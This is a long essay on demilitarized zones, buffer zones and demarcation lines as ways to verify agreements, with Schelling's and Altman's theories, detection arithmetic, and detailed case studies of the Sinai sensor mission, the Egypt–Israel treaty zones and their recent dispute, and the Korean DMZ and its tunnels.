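# Demilitarized Zones, Demarcation Lines and Separate Domains as Ways to Show That an Agreement Is Kept

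## How staying out of a place makes a promise checkable

A demilitarized zone is an area from which the parties to an agreement exclude certain military forces, weapons or installations. States have set up such zones after wars and along disputed borders, and they have drawn lines that troops may not cross. After the First World War, the victors barred the German army from the Rhineland. The Korean armistice of 1953 put a strip four kilometres wide between two armies, and in 1959 twelve governments agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. A more speculative question is whether a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work) could similarly show good faith by confining itself to space.

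Demilitarized zones separate soldiers who might otherwise start shooting by accident, and they increase the distance an attacker must cover. They also provide evidence of whether an agreement is being kept. A government cannot easily tell whether its neighbour will attack, because that depends on plans that a few people hold in their heads and can change overnight. Even a peaceful neighbour has trouble proving that it has no such plan, because an aggressor would give the same assurances. If the neighbour instead promises to keep its tanks out of a strip along the border, an observer with binoculars can check whether any are there.

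An observer who sees an empty strip learns only that no attack has started by that route. A state that plans to attack next spring can keep the strip empty all winter. A zone also does not remove the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make others believe it will keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. But the zone gives the others a chance to see a violation early, when excluded forces or activity return.

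### Kinds of zone and line

Governments use these terms loosely, so this section defines them. A demilitarized zone excludes agreed forces, weapons or installations, though civilians may live there, as they did in the Rhineland. A buffer zone lies between two parties, and both keep out of it. A third party often patrols it, as United Nations peacekeepers do in the zone across Cyprus. A demarcation line is an agreed line that forces may not cross, whether or not it is a legal border. The best-known example runs down the middle of the Korean demilitarized zone.

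In a limited-force zone, an agreement allows only certain types of forces, in limited numbers. Under its 1979 peace treaty with Israel, for example, Egypt may keep one division in western Sinai. A separate domain is a whole region or environment, such as Antarctica, that the parties assign to one party or one use. These categories overlap, as in Korea, where the strip is both a demilitarized zone and a buffer zone and has a demarcation line inside it.

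### When absence is informative

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. An empty place is good evidence only if four things are true.

Both sides must agree where the line runs. If their maps differ, a patrol may cross the line on one map but not on the other, and even a photograph showing exactly where the patrol was will not settle the dispute.

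Observers must be able to tell forbidden things from permitted ones. This is hard when equipment is dual use, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma, in which states want to curb a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that in talks between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which are easy to recognize, but failed to limit air forces, partly because factories for commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers.

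One solution is to ban the harmless version too. Coe and Vaynman consider a ban on making any mechanized vehicle, civilian or military, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for a modern economy. A zone makes this kind of crude rule practical, because a country can probably keep trucks out of a strip of desert even though no country can give them up entirely.

The place must also be one that somebody can watch, either from outside by national technical means (a state's own satellites, aircraft and sensors) or through on-site inspection by observers entitled to visit. Both methods work well in desert and poorly where there is forest, cloud or tunnels. Small mobile objects are hard to monitor anywhere. The intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s, for example, travelled on launchers that could move at night and escape detection by satellites.

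Finally, a breach must leave time to respond. The time between when a breach can be seen and when it does harm is called warning time. Battleships gave long warning because they took years to build. If warning time is close to zero, even a perfect report of a violation comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Schelling on where lines hold

Parties could agree on any line or number, but some limits hold better than others. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of why in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) starts from people who cannot talk to each other, such as two parachutists who land apart with the same map and have to meet. Each has to pick the spot he expects the other to expect, rather than the one he likes best, so both head for whatever stands out on the map.

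He then considers two commanders with conflicting interests, each wanting as much ground as possible without a battle. They too need a line that each can expect the other to accept, and a conspicuous feature of the terrain can supply one even if it favours one side. The same logic applies when the parties can talk. An army that retreats to a river can plausibly make its stand there, because the river is the obvious place to stop. If it gives up the river, its enemy has no particular reason to think it will stop at the next field. Similarly, if the advancing side crosses the river, that step looks like the first of many.

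The river's strength as a limit depends on what each side believes the other will infer from a crossing, not on how hard the river is to cross. A parallel of latitude can serve as a limit in the same way, even though it has no physical existence.

Two sides could independently settle on using no nuclear weapons, but they have no simple way to settle on any other number. In a passage from his later *Arms and Influence*, which the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces, Schelling asks what would follow if a war admitted "some" nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" He also notes that the Yalu, between Manchuria and North Korea, is distinctive both as a river and as a national boundary.

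A ban on all soldiers in a zone is easier to check than a limit of five hundred, because a single soldier breaks it and nobody needs to count. Under the limit, the five-hundred-and-first soldier is a trivial excess, and so is each one after that.

The argument has limits. A conspicuous line may run in a bad place, through a town or along the wrong side of a ridge. Shared expectations also restrain only a party that fears what the other side will conclude. Armies crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in both directions in 1950, although both sides understood that crossing it was a major step. This is consistent with Schelling's account, which implies only that both sides would understand the significance of crossing.

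### Altman on small seizures

The political scientist Dan Altman studies what happens at less clear lines. He uses "red line" to mean a limit that one party sets and threatens to punish others for crossing. Such lines are meant to deter a fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines as taking something limited without the other side's consent, betting that the other side will let it go rather than fight back. He compares it to an armed thief who grabs his victim's wallet without shooting him or demanding that he hand it over, and expects no fight over its return.

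Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that four weaknesses in a red line invite a challenger to take something, because each gives the defender an excuse to do nothing. The line may be arbitrary, with nothing to set it apart from a slightly different line. It may be imprecise, so nobody is sure where it runs. It may be incomplete and leave a way around it, such as a ban on soldiers that still lets police with heavy weapons enter. Or it may be unverifiable, so the challenger can cross it and deny having done so.

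Altman's data cover land grabs since 1918, and two-thirds of them targeted a geographical gray area, meaning either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island placed awkwardly between two states. That share does not show how dangerous a gray area is, since many may go undisturbed for decades. Altman also claims that gray areas make land grabs more likely because a challenger can gain ground there with less risk of war.

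Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, one of which, in the Falklands, provoked a war. He adds that in the last century no third party fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure.

The emptiness that makes a demilitarized zone easy to check also makes it easy to seize. Altman often favours tripwires, small forces that an invader would have to attack to seize the territory. He regards the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkaku islands, which China also claims, as a serious vulnerability. Parties to a demilitarized zone deliberately give up their tripwires. They can post observers there instead, but observers deter a seizure only if some government will act on their reports.

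### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman explain why states rarely agree to inspections of their armies as an alternative to a zone. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons will also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side an advantage worth exploiting. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

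Their model puts the need for transparency into an inequality. In each period the watched party may try to arm in secret, at a cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Let G be what the cheater gains by succeeding compared with being punished, S the total value that the deal creates over having no deal, and δ a discount on future payoffs. Covert cheating does not pay, given a suitable division of that value, if

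δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the net temptation. With the invented values δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, detection has to work about 16% of the time if a period of cheating has a 10% chance of success. If that chance is 30%, detection has to work about 78% of the time, so fast breaches need much closer monitoring.

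Coe and Vaynman show that if openness carried no military risk, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. The risk is the obstacle, and their starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

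Coe and Vaynman's explanation concerns limits on arms, but it applies fairly directly to zones, which they do not discuss. How much an inspection gives away depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being inspected. A strip that an army has left contains no headquarters, arsenals or factories, so inspectors can walk all of it and learn little except that it is empty. Often they don't need to enter, because satellites can do much of the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only what each side could monitor by itself. If the parties want people on the ground, they can invite an outsider to report only on compliance, provided that both trust the outsider to stay honest and keep out the other side's spies.

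A promise to stay out of a zone is limited. Checking that the zone is empty doesn't show how large an army is, and the zone offers no protection against missiles with enough range to cross it. Observers at the edge may also see further into the neighbouring country than its government would like.

### Looks and hours

How much watching is enough depends on two pieces of arithmetic. Suppose that each look at a zone has a probability p of catching a breach that is under way, and that looks succeed or fail independently. All n looks miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one catches the breach with probability

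1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each look independently has a 10% chance of catching a breach, ten looks catch it 65% of the time and thirty looks 96%. If the chance is 1%, it takes 299 looks to reach 95%. A zone can therefore be monitored well with mediocre sensors, provided they look often and the breach lasts.

The weak point is the assumption that the looks are independent. If an intruder has found a tunnel that the sensors cannot detect, a thousand looks are no more useful than one. False alarms accumulate by the same formula. A sensor that wrongly reports a breach once in a hundred looks has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred looks. Coe and Vaynman observe that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since a party that may be punished even while complying has less reason to comply. A rule that nothing may enter helps because it leaves fewer innocent things to set off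 a sensor.

The other calculation gives the warning time for an intruder that observers spot as it enters:

warning time = depth of the zone ÷ speed of the intruder.

The time needed to cross a demilitarized zone depends on both its depth and the speed of the force crossing it. A column of vehicles moving at 20 km/h needs 10 hours to cross 200 km and 12 minutes to cross 4 km. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h crosses 200 km in a little over 13 minutes, so a zone deep enough to protect against tanks may offer almost no protection against bombers.

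Late detection uses up some of those hours. Suppose a satellite or patrol checks once an hour, with an even chance of spotting the column each time, and the defender needs six hours to bring up its own troops. In the 200 km zone, that leaves four hours for detection, which allows four checks and a 94% chance of spotting the column in time. In the 4 km strip, the column will usually be across before the first check, so watchers have to look continuously and the defending troops have to be in position already.

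## Sinai: sensors, force limits and outside monitors

The Sinai Peninsula is a triangle of desert between the Suez Canal and Israel, with few residents and few roads. After the Suez war of 1956, the United Nations stationed its first armed peacekeepers, the UN Emergency Force, on the Egyptian side of the frontier. Israel refused to have them on its own side, so the force depended on Egypt's permission alone. When President Nasser of Egypt told it to leave in May 1967, the UN secretary-general, U Thant, withdrew it because he held that peacekeepers could not remain in a country against its will. Egypt also closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping that month, and in June Israel attacked and captured the whole peninsula.

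A zone that depends on consent ends when a party withdraws that consent, but peacekeepers can at least make the end visible. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) quotes Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the second UN force in Sinai, on the choice that peacekeepers impose on an attacker. The attacker can order them aside, which warns his opponent, or drive through them and take the blame. Nasser's order in 1967 was a warning of that kind. Vannoni thinks Israeli leaders still remembered it in 1975, when they had to decide whose reports about the demilitarized desert they would accept.

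### Two passes in exchange for a warning

Egypt attacked across the canal on 6 October 1973. By the ceasefire later that month, Israeli troops had crossed the other way and surrounded an Egyptian army. The two forces were entangled, and an Egyptian field marshal counted 452 incidents between the ceasefire and the first disengagement agreement. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, flew back and forth between the two governments to get them to separate their armies.

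Under that first agreement, signed on 18 January 1974 and now called Sinai I, Israel pulled back to high ground about 20 km east of the canal. UN troops patrolled a buffer zone 165 km long and 6 to 10 km wide. On each side lay a limited-force zone of similar width, where that side's army could keep up to 7,000 troops, 30 tanks and 72 artillery pieces. During the withdrawal, UN soldiers took over each strip from the Israelis, held it for a few hours and passed it to the Egyptians. Afterwards, UN soldiers inspected the limited-force zones while American aircraft photographed the area from high altitude. Israel made a similar agreement with Syria over the Golan Heights later that year.

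The second agreement was much harder to reach because it concerned the Giddi and Mitla passes. These cut through a ridge about 30 km from the canal and are the main route for a heavy mechanized force crossing Sinai. Israel had supplied its troops through them in 1973. Egypt wanted Israel out of the passes and the Sinai oil fields, which then provided about half of Israel's oil. Shimon Peres, the Israeli defence minister, objected in March 1975 that Israel needed twelve hours of warning and the proposed line would leave it six.

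Talks broke down that month. Israel wanted Egypt to renounce belligerency formally, which President Sadat could not do without appearing to abandon the other Arab states. Israel also wanted to keep an electronic listening station by the Giddi Pass, and Sadat refused. But in June he told President Ford that he might accept Americans there, and this became the basis for the eventual deal. Under its terms, Israel would leave the passes, and American civilians would watch the entrances and immediately tell both sides if any army moved in. Israel would keep its station inside the new buffer zone, and Egypt would get one of its own facing the Israeli lines.

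Israel gave up the ground and received information about it in return. As part of the deal, Washington also gave Israel assurances about its oil supply, settled details of the US-Israeli military relationship, and paid $13 million for the Egyptian station.

The parties signed Sinai II on 4 September 1975. Each could now keep up to 8,000 troops, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces in its limited-force zone, and the artillery could have a range of no more than 12 km. Neither could place weapons within range of the other's line. UN teams marked the lines with white, numbered oil drums, each within sight of the last. They inspected the limited-force zones every two weeks, and either party could demand an extra inspection within 24 hours. American aircraft flew over every seven to ten days, and the UN now received the same results as the two governments. Under Sinai I, it had seen the photographs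 only when one side complained.

The drafters also addressed the weakness exposed in 1967. The United States could withdraw its civilians only if it judged them in danger or no longer needed. It promised to treat a request to end the mission as conclusive if both parties made it, but made no such promise about a request from only one.

### How an alarm became a report

The Americans in the passes belonged to the Sinai Field Mission. The State Department directed the mission, and E-Systems, a Texas contractor, operated it. Congress had barred serving military and intelligence personnel from running it, and the agreement limited its staff to 200. Construction began on 23 January 1976, and the mission opened on 22 February.

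Because of the haste, the base camp was built in the wrong place. Surveyors had marked the site with rocks, but the builders could not find them and put the camp somewhere else. The camp was supposed to double as the lookout for the western entrance to the Giddi Pass, which was out of sight from the new location. That entrance never got a watch station, so patrols had to drive out to check alarms there until technicians installed a television camera in 1977.

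There were four sensor fields, one at each end of each pass, and the mission monitored 620 km² in all. Nobody recorded the exact number of sensors, but Vannoni puts it at between 200 and 300. Most were seismic sensors, battery-powered boxes that picked up ground vibrations from a vehicle up to 500 m away or a person up to 50 m away. Technicians set these out in strings of three at right angles to the road, so that a heavy vehicle would set off the far boxes as well as the near one and give the operators a rough idea of its weight.

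They later added other types of sensor to detect what vibrations alone could not show. If a seismic sensor triggered three times within 20 seconds, an attached microphone switched on for 15 seconds. A magnetic sensor could detect a truck at 15 to 20 m and a person with a rifle at 3 or 4 m. Cables under the roads responded to weight, and the order in which a traveller broke a pair of infrared beams showed his direction.

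When a sensor triggered, it sent a radio signal to the nearest watch station, where a pen recorder marked a strip of paper. The two operators on duty estimated the number, size, speed and direction of the people or vehicles, then checked visually. With binoculars and a telescope they could see a large vehicle 20 km away by day, and with image intensifiers about 5 km away at night. If they judged the movement illegal, they radioed a State Department officer at the base camp, who sent the same message by teletype to Jerusalem, Cairo and the UN. A report could reach both governments within five minutes of a violation. A joint commission under a UN chairman met every month to settle remaining disputes.

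The sensors were unclassified models that the United States could export, including some types it had used in Vietnam, and they transmitted without encryption. Vannoni counts this simplicity as an advantage, since neither side had much reason to suspect a hidden purpose in a device it could understand. When Israel asked for the western sensor fields to be moved nearer the Egyptian lines, the Americans refused, because they intended only to warn of movement into the passes. The Americans also had to inspect the two national listening stations for weapons and excess staff, but participants believed that Israel had removed its most sensitive equipment beforehand. Coe and Vaynman identify the information that inspections reveal as an obstacle to arms control, but here the inspected party could limit what inspectors learned by removing equipment before they arrived.

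### Two hundred alarms a day

The sensors went off about 200 times a day on average. Nearly all the causes were innocent, such as supply trucks, UN patrols, low-flying aircraft and gazelles. Rodents gnawed through the connectors because they liked the salt from the technicians' sweat, until the technicians started wearing gloves. Torgerson, a journalist who visited a watch station in 1976, reported in *Camels not deterred by surveillance* that operators could recognize a camel from the spacing of the marks on the recording paper. The camels were usually accompanied by Bedouin, who were looking for water and had not been told about the agreement. UN soldiers went out to escort them away and often lost them among the caves.

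Between 22 February 1976 and 25 January 1980, the joint commission received reports of 90 violations, all of which Vannoni calls minor. The monitors attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt. Another 19 involved unidentified aircraft, and 2 involved unidentified people.

At 200 activations a day over 1,433 days, the sensors were activated about 287,000 times, or some 3,200 times for each of the 90 reported violations. The number of activations for each violation the sensors detected was even higher, because they did not detect all 90. Observers also kept watch by eye, and ground sensors are poor at identifying aircraft. Excluding aircraft violations leaves 71, or about 4,000 activations for each. Vannoni does not say how many of those 71 the sensors detected first.

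These figures show why the operators in the watch stations mattered. A violation occurred about once every 16 days. If the operators had mistaken one harmless activation in a hundred for a breach, they would have made two false accusations a day. With an error rate of one in a thousand, they would have made about 287 over the whole period, three times the number of reports they actually made. Even if all 90 reports had been wrong, the error rate would have been about one in 3,200. Sending a patrol to each alarm would also have been impractical, requiring one every seven minutes, day and night. MITRE, an engineering firm, considered such a system in 1977 and found it unworkable because some 6,000 authorized vehicles drove through the sensor fields each month.

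The figures are much less informative about what the mission missed. We would expect few reports if both armies behaved well, but also if some intruders went undetected. Operators tested the sensors by walking and driving through the fields, and some recalled that both armies had deliberately tested the system too. But none of the sensors could signal that somebody had tampered with it. The best reason to think the monitors missed nothing serious is that a tank column is far easier to detect than a Bedouin on foot.

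The tally also does not show that Israel kept the agreement less faithfully than Egypt. The eastern sensor fields lay at the edge of the buffer zone, with only a thin Israeli limited-force zone behind them, while the western fields were well away from the Egyptian lines. The lines were poorly marked at first, and a wrong turn by an Israeli driver was much more likely to be counted as a violation than one by an Egyptian driver.

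The monitors also cleared up false alarms early on. When Israeli soldiers practised with small arms, and when Egyptian workers blasted rock for a building site, the other side feared that the war had started again. The field mission could tell them within minutes what the noise was.

Over this period the mission cost $92.7 million, roughly a million dollars for each violation reported. Siilasvuo thought the mission added little. In his view, it covered a tiny part of the desert with old-fashioned equipment, and Israel's own devices at the Giddi Pass were better. Vannoni replies that the Israeli station was built to intercept signals from far away, could not see the Mitla Pass, and had only a limited view of the Giddi.

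In 1977, however, auditors from the US General Accounting Office found that the surveillance was less important than having Americans there. The Pentagon had advised that fewer people could run the sensors remotely, but officials wanted a visible presence. An army heading for the passes would have had to go through American civilians. The mission was therefore partly a tripwire in Altman's sense, and both sides wanted it there. This makes it hard to say how much of the calm was due to the sensors. Vannoni, whose centre at Sandia National Laboratories recommends such systems to other regions, considers the monitoring a major contributor to the peace treaty of 1979. But Sadat had begun to turn from the Soviet Union to the United States before the sensors were installed.

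### Zones A to D and a force outside the UN

Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty on 26 March 1979. Israel agreed to leave Sinai entirely, which it did by April 1982, and Egypt agreed to limit the military forces it kept there. The treaty divides the area into four zones, running from west to east.

| Zone | Where it lies | Forces the treaty allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | East of the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanized infantry division, with up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks |
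| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian battalions, up to 4,000 troops, with light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civilian police, and international observers |
| D | A narrow strip on the Israeli side | Four Israeli infantry battalions, up to 4,000 troops, with no tanks or artillery |

The limits tighten towards the border, so an Egyptian armoured force would have to cross most of the peninsula before it reached Israel. Israel's zone is only a few kilometres deep, because Israel has no comparable stretch of empty land to give up. The treaty therefore restricts Egypt on its own territory far more than it restricts Israel.

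UN troops were supposed to monitor all this. The Camp David Accords, which preceded the treaty, provided that the peacekeepers could leave only after a unanimous vote in the Security Council. This was meant to prevent a repeat of 1967, when UN peacekeepers left Sinai after Egypt withdrew its consent. But the force also needed Soviet consent to stay, and in July 1979 Soviet opposition in the Council ended its mandate, although both Egypt and Israel wanted it to remain.

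Egypt and Israel first asked the Sinai Field Mission to take over the inspections. In April 1982 the new Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) replaced it. The MFO is independent of the UN and has its headquarters in Rome. Egypt, Israel and the United States provide most of its funding. It started with about 2,500 people, including an American infantry battalion. Its observers count troops and weapons in person and survey the zones from the air, and either party can request an inspection, which must take place within 48 hours. Disputes go first to liaison officers in the field, then to a committee of generals and finally to ministers. The MFO reports its findings to the two governments, not to the public.

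Under the treaty, either party can ask for a review of the security arrangements, and the two can amend them by agreement. They have also developed a simpler procedure, which the MFO calls Agreed Activities. One government asks to bring in a particular force beyond the limits, and if the other agrees, the observers check against the adjusted figure instead of the treaty's. In 2005, when Israel left Gaza, the two governments made a separate agreement that let Egypt post 750 border guards along the Gaza frontier, in a zone otherwise reserved for police.

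The big exceptions came after 2011, when jihadist groups, one of which later joined Islamic State, started attacking Egyptian forces in Sinai. Israel accepted Egyptian troops beyond what the treaty allowed and itself attacked the positions of the group that joined Islamic State, according to Nowacka and Wojnarowicz (2024) in *Egypt on Twinned Mission to Secure Sinai and Halt the Gaza War*. They estimate that the group shrank from about 1,300 members in 2018 to about 500 in 2023.

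### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The Egyptian troops stayed in Sinai, and after war began in Gaza in October 2023, Egypt sent more because it feared that Israel would drive Palestinians across the border. In January 2025 Yechiel Leiter, Israel's ambassador in Washington, told American Jewish leaders that Egypt had built bases suited only to offensive operations. He called this "a clear violation", according to JNS's *Israel challenges Egypt on secret Sinai military buildup*. Egyptian officials proposed American mediation and blamed the alarm on edited and fabricated videos.

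The most detailed accusations come from Eliyahu Dekel, a retired Israeli lieutenant colonel who has tracked Egyptian compliance since the treaty's early days. Israel Hayom's *Egypt increases Sinai military presence, violates peace treaty* reported in February 2025 that he counts four times the 22,000 troops the treaty allows in western Sinai, and camps for 180 battalions where it allows 47. He also points to three new airfields, and to a hundred tanks at El-Arish, where the treaty permits none. These figures are his own, but a source in the same article, who said the Israeli authorities had checked, confirmed that there were violations, while adding that the situation was "better than it was in the past".

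In September 2025 Prime Minister Netanyahu gave the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, a list of alleged violations and asked Washington to press Egypt to reduce its forces, according to an Axios account relayed in TRT World's *Israel reportedly asks US to pressure Egypt to reduce military build-up*. Israeli officials complained of runways long enough for fighter jets and underground sites that could hold missiles, though they conceded that they had no evidence of missiles there. They also said that the MFO was flying fewer surveillance missions, which made the sites harder to monitor.

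Egypt replied that its forces were there to guard the border against terrorism and smuggling, in "prior coordination with the parties to the peace treaty", and that it had never violated a treaty. Israeli troops took over the Philadelphi Corridor, the strip of Gaza along the Egyptian border, in May 2024, and Sisi accused Israel of exceeding the treaty's limits there. Margolis acknowledges the accusation in *Two Egyptian Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* but rejects it. Residents of the Egyptian side told reporters for The New Arab's *Egypt Sinai military build-up prompts Israeli surveillance* (2025) that they had seen Israeli tanks and armoured personnel carriers across the border, where for years there had been only jeeps. If those tanks were inside Zone D and Egypt had not agreed to them, Israel broke the treaty too.

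The American position is the least clear of the three. The United States brokered the treaty and guarantees it, so a public finding from Washington would carry great weight. But an Egyptian official told Axios that the Trump administration had not raised the matter with Cairo recently. Egypt has an interest in saying this, although it is consistent with the administration wanting both governments' help over Gaza.

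According to Yerushalmi in *Netanyahu planning Cairo trip to sign multibillion-dollar gas deal with Egypt*, the two militaries continued to coordinate on security during two years without diplomatic contact. However, Israel's energy minister delayed a $35 billion gas deal and gave the security disagreements as one reason.

The argument was still going on in the autumn of 2026, and Israeli commentators had begun to worry about the railway that Egypt is building across Sinai. Ayoub's *The iron tracks of Sinai* (2026) calls the 500 km line a major logistics corridor and argues that Israel must scrutinize it because capabilities count for more than reassurances. The railway is clearly dual-use, since it can carry tanks as well as cement. On 15 October Sisi recalled that Netanyahu had once asked him why Egypt was buying weapons, and said Netanyahu "knows very well that Egypt will never pose a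 threat" (World Israel News, *Sisi insists Egypt wants peace, while Netanyahu fears military buildup means war*, 2026).

### Do agreed exceptions preserve a zone or wear it away?

The case for exceptions is strong. Had Israel insisted on the treaty's text after 2011, Egypt would have had to fight a jihadist insurgency near the border with police and a few light battalions, or else break the treaty openly. Neither would have been good for Israel, and without exceptions the treaty might not have lasted until 2026. A former Israeli ambassador to Egypt, whom Israel Hayom does not name, defends the arrangement along similar lines. He says that Israel allowed the deployments through a long-standing coordination mechanism, and that intelligence agencies and the MFO are responsible for checking them.

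But the exceptions made it harder for outside observers to prove a breach. If the treaty allows no tanks at El-Arish, a commercial satellite photograph of one there proves a breach. If Israel can approve exceptions, the same photograph could show either a breach or a permitted deployment. Observers can't tell which without seeing the approvals, which the governments do not publish. Much of the present dispute is about these approvals. Egypt says it coordinated its deployments in advance, while Israel Hayom's sources, possibly describing the same tanks, say that Israel always approved them after the troops were already there.

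Israel can refuse if Egypt asks before moving forces in. If Egypt moves them first, Israel has to choose between consenting and quarrelling publicly with a neighbour whose cooperation it needs, which looks very much like the fait accompli that Altman describes. Yagil Henkin, an Israeli military analyst quoted by JNS, says that Egypt came to move first and get approval afterwards, and that forces stayed after they were no longer needed. The exceptions also abandoned the limit of zero tanks, a conspicuous limit of the kind Schelling describes, without replacing it.

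Construction is a more lasting problem than troops, because troops can leave, while camps, runways and tunnels remain and would speed up a future build-up. The negotiators of the 1975 Sinai II agreement anticipated this and banned any new fortifications or installations for forces larger than the agreed size in the newly opened part of Egypt's limited-force zone. Under such a rule, an inspector can object to an empty barracks. Israeli officials who worry about empty underground chambers are raising the same kind of objection, although a chamber's purpose is harder to establish than a camp's capacity, and Egypt may have an innocent explanation that it prefers not to give.

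None of this means that Egypt is preparing for war. The two states have not fought in Sinai since 1973, despite the assassination of Sadat, a revolution in Cairo and several wars in Gaza. The zones are only part of the reason. In May 1978 Israel's president asked General Siilasvuo whether Israel could trust the Egyptians. He replied that he would not trust anybody, and advised Israel to build ties with Egypt that would make it in Egypt's interest to keep the agreement.

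The exceptions have probably helped preserve the peace while making the zone a worse source of evidence about it. Much of that damage came from how the two governments handled them. Egypt could have requested each deployment before moving troops, stating their number and an expiry date, and the two governments could have published the terms. As the insurgency weakened, Israel would have had to decide every year or so whether to renew its permission, and everyone could have seen that a tank that stayed past its date was a breach.

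## Korea: a marked line between armies that do not trust each other

The two sides in Korea have had to do most of the checking themselves, and neither believes the other, whereas in Sinai both governments accepted reports from American civilians stationed between them.

The Korean War stopped on 27 July 1953 with an armistice, an agreement between military commanders to cease fire. No peace treaty has followed. The American general who led the United Nations Command, the coalition that had fought for South Korea, signed for one side, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders signed for the other. South Korea's president wanted to keep fighting and refused to sign.

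### What the commanders agreed

Under *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953), the two sides drew a Military Demarcation Line on a map and each withdrew two kilometres from it. The strip between them runs about 240 km across the peninsula. The armies had 72 hours to remove their troops and another 45 days to clear their mines and barbed wire. They also had to put up markers along the line and along both edges of the zone.

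Neither soldiers nor civilians may cross the line without permission from the Military Armistice Commission, a joint body. They also need its permission to enter the zone, unless they are doing civil administration or relief work. Each side may have at most 1,000 people doing such work in the zone at once.

The commission had ten senior officers, five from each side, and no chairman. It could send observer teams, with equal numbers of officers from each side, to investigate reported breaches in the zone. The senior officer on either side could send some of these teams without asking the other side. But the commission could settle violations only by negotiation, so even when one side started an investigation over the other's objections, a joint finding required both sides to agree.

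A second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, worked mainly outside the zone. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in the war. The commanders had banned reinforcements, so new soldiers could arrive only to replace others who left, and new weapons only to replace old ones of the same type. The commission's inspectors were to check this at five ports of entry in each half of Korea. The commanders also ruled out any examination of secret weapon designs, so they had already met the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can reveal too much.

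The ban on new weapons lasted four years. The UN Command accused the North of bringing in combat aircraft and obstructing the inspectors. It expelled the inspectors from southern ports in 1956 and renounced the ban in 1957, and the United States brought nuclear weapons into the South the following year. The North accused the Americans of wrecking the armistice. The joint commission lasted until the 1990s, when the North stopped attending because the UN Command had appointed a South Korean general as its chief delegate. Since then, no body with members from both sides has investigated anything in the zone under the armistice.

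### A demilitarized zone with soldiers in it

Both armies used the exception for civil administration to send soldiers back into the zone, calling them police. The commanders had expected some police there and had left the joint commission to decide what arms they could carry. In the 1960s the armies' lookouts grew into fortified guard posts with machine guns, and each side blamed the other for starting it. A rule that admits a few armed police has no obvious stopping point of the kind Schelling looks for.

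By 2018 the North had about 160 guard posts in the zone and the South about 60, judging by the figures in Shephard Media's *North Korea blows up frontline bunkers*. The limit of 1,000 people per side would have allowed the North about six people per post and the South about sixteen. A southern post usually housed a platoon of around thirty, so the limit probably had little effect by then.

The zone is still a serious obstacle to an invasion. Soldiers at a guard post can start a firefight, but an invading army would have to get its tanks through mines, fences and anti-tank walls on a few usable roads while the other side watched. No army has tried since 1953. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the zone, because both sides have large forces behind it, including American troops in the South. Northern artillery can still reach Seoul without crossing the zone.

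### Four tunnels

An army can get past such an obstacle by digging under it. The commanders' agreement required ground, naval and air forces to respect the zone. It did not specifically mention the earth beneath the zone, but anyone who walked under the line would still be crossing it without permission.

Between 1974 and 1990 South Korea announced that it had found four tunnels running under the line from the north. A patrol found the first in November 1974 after seeing steam rise from the ground. It was less than half a metre below the surface and ran about a kilometre past the line. Five days later an explosive device inside it killed an American naval officer and a South Korean marine officer who were investigating.

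The second tunnel was at least 50 m down, in rock. South Korean soldiers had heard blasting beneath them, and drilling crews located the tunnel in March 1975. A North Korean who defected in 1974 led the army to the third tunnel. He said that he had worked on tunnels near Panmunjom, the village where the joint commission met. The army drilled boreholes in the area and lined them with water-filled pipes, and in June 1978 an underground explosion blew the water out of one of the pipes. Diggers broke into the tunnel that October, 73 m down and only 44 km from Seoul. They reached the fourth, 145 m under the mountains further east, in March 1990, again after drilling for it.

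People watching the surface found one of the four tunnels, and only because it was so shallow. There was little else for them to see. The third tunnel is about 1.6 km long and roughly 2 m high and wide, so the diggers had to remove some 6,400 cubic metres of rock. That is 640 ten-cubic-metre truckloads, or one every two or three days if the work took four years.

The UN Command and the South Korean government called the tunnels invasion routes. They pointed out that the drill marks in the walls run south and that the floors slope so water drains north. North Korea denied digging the tunnels and accused the South of fabricating them. According to the South, North Korea also said the third tunnel was an old coal mine, and someone had blackened its granite walls to look like coal.

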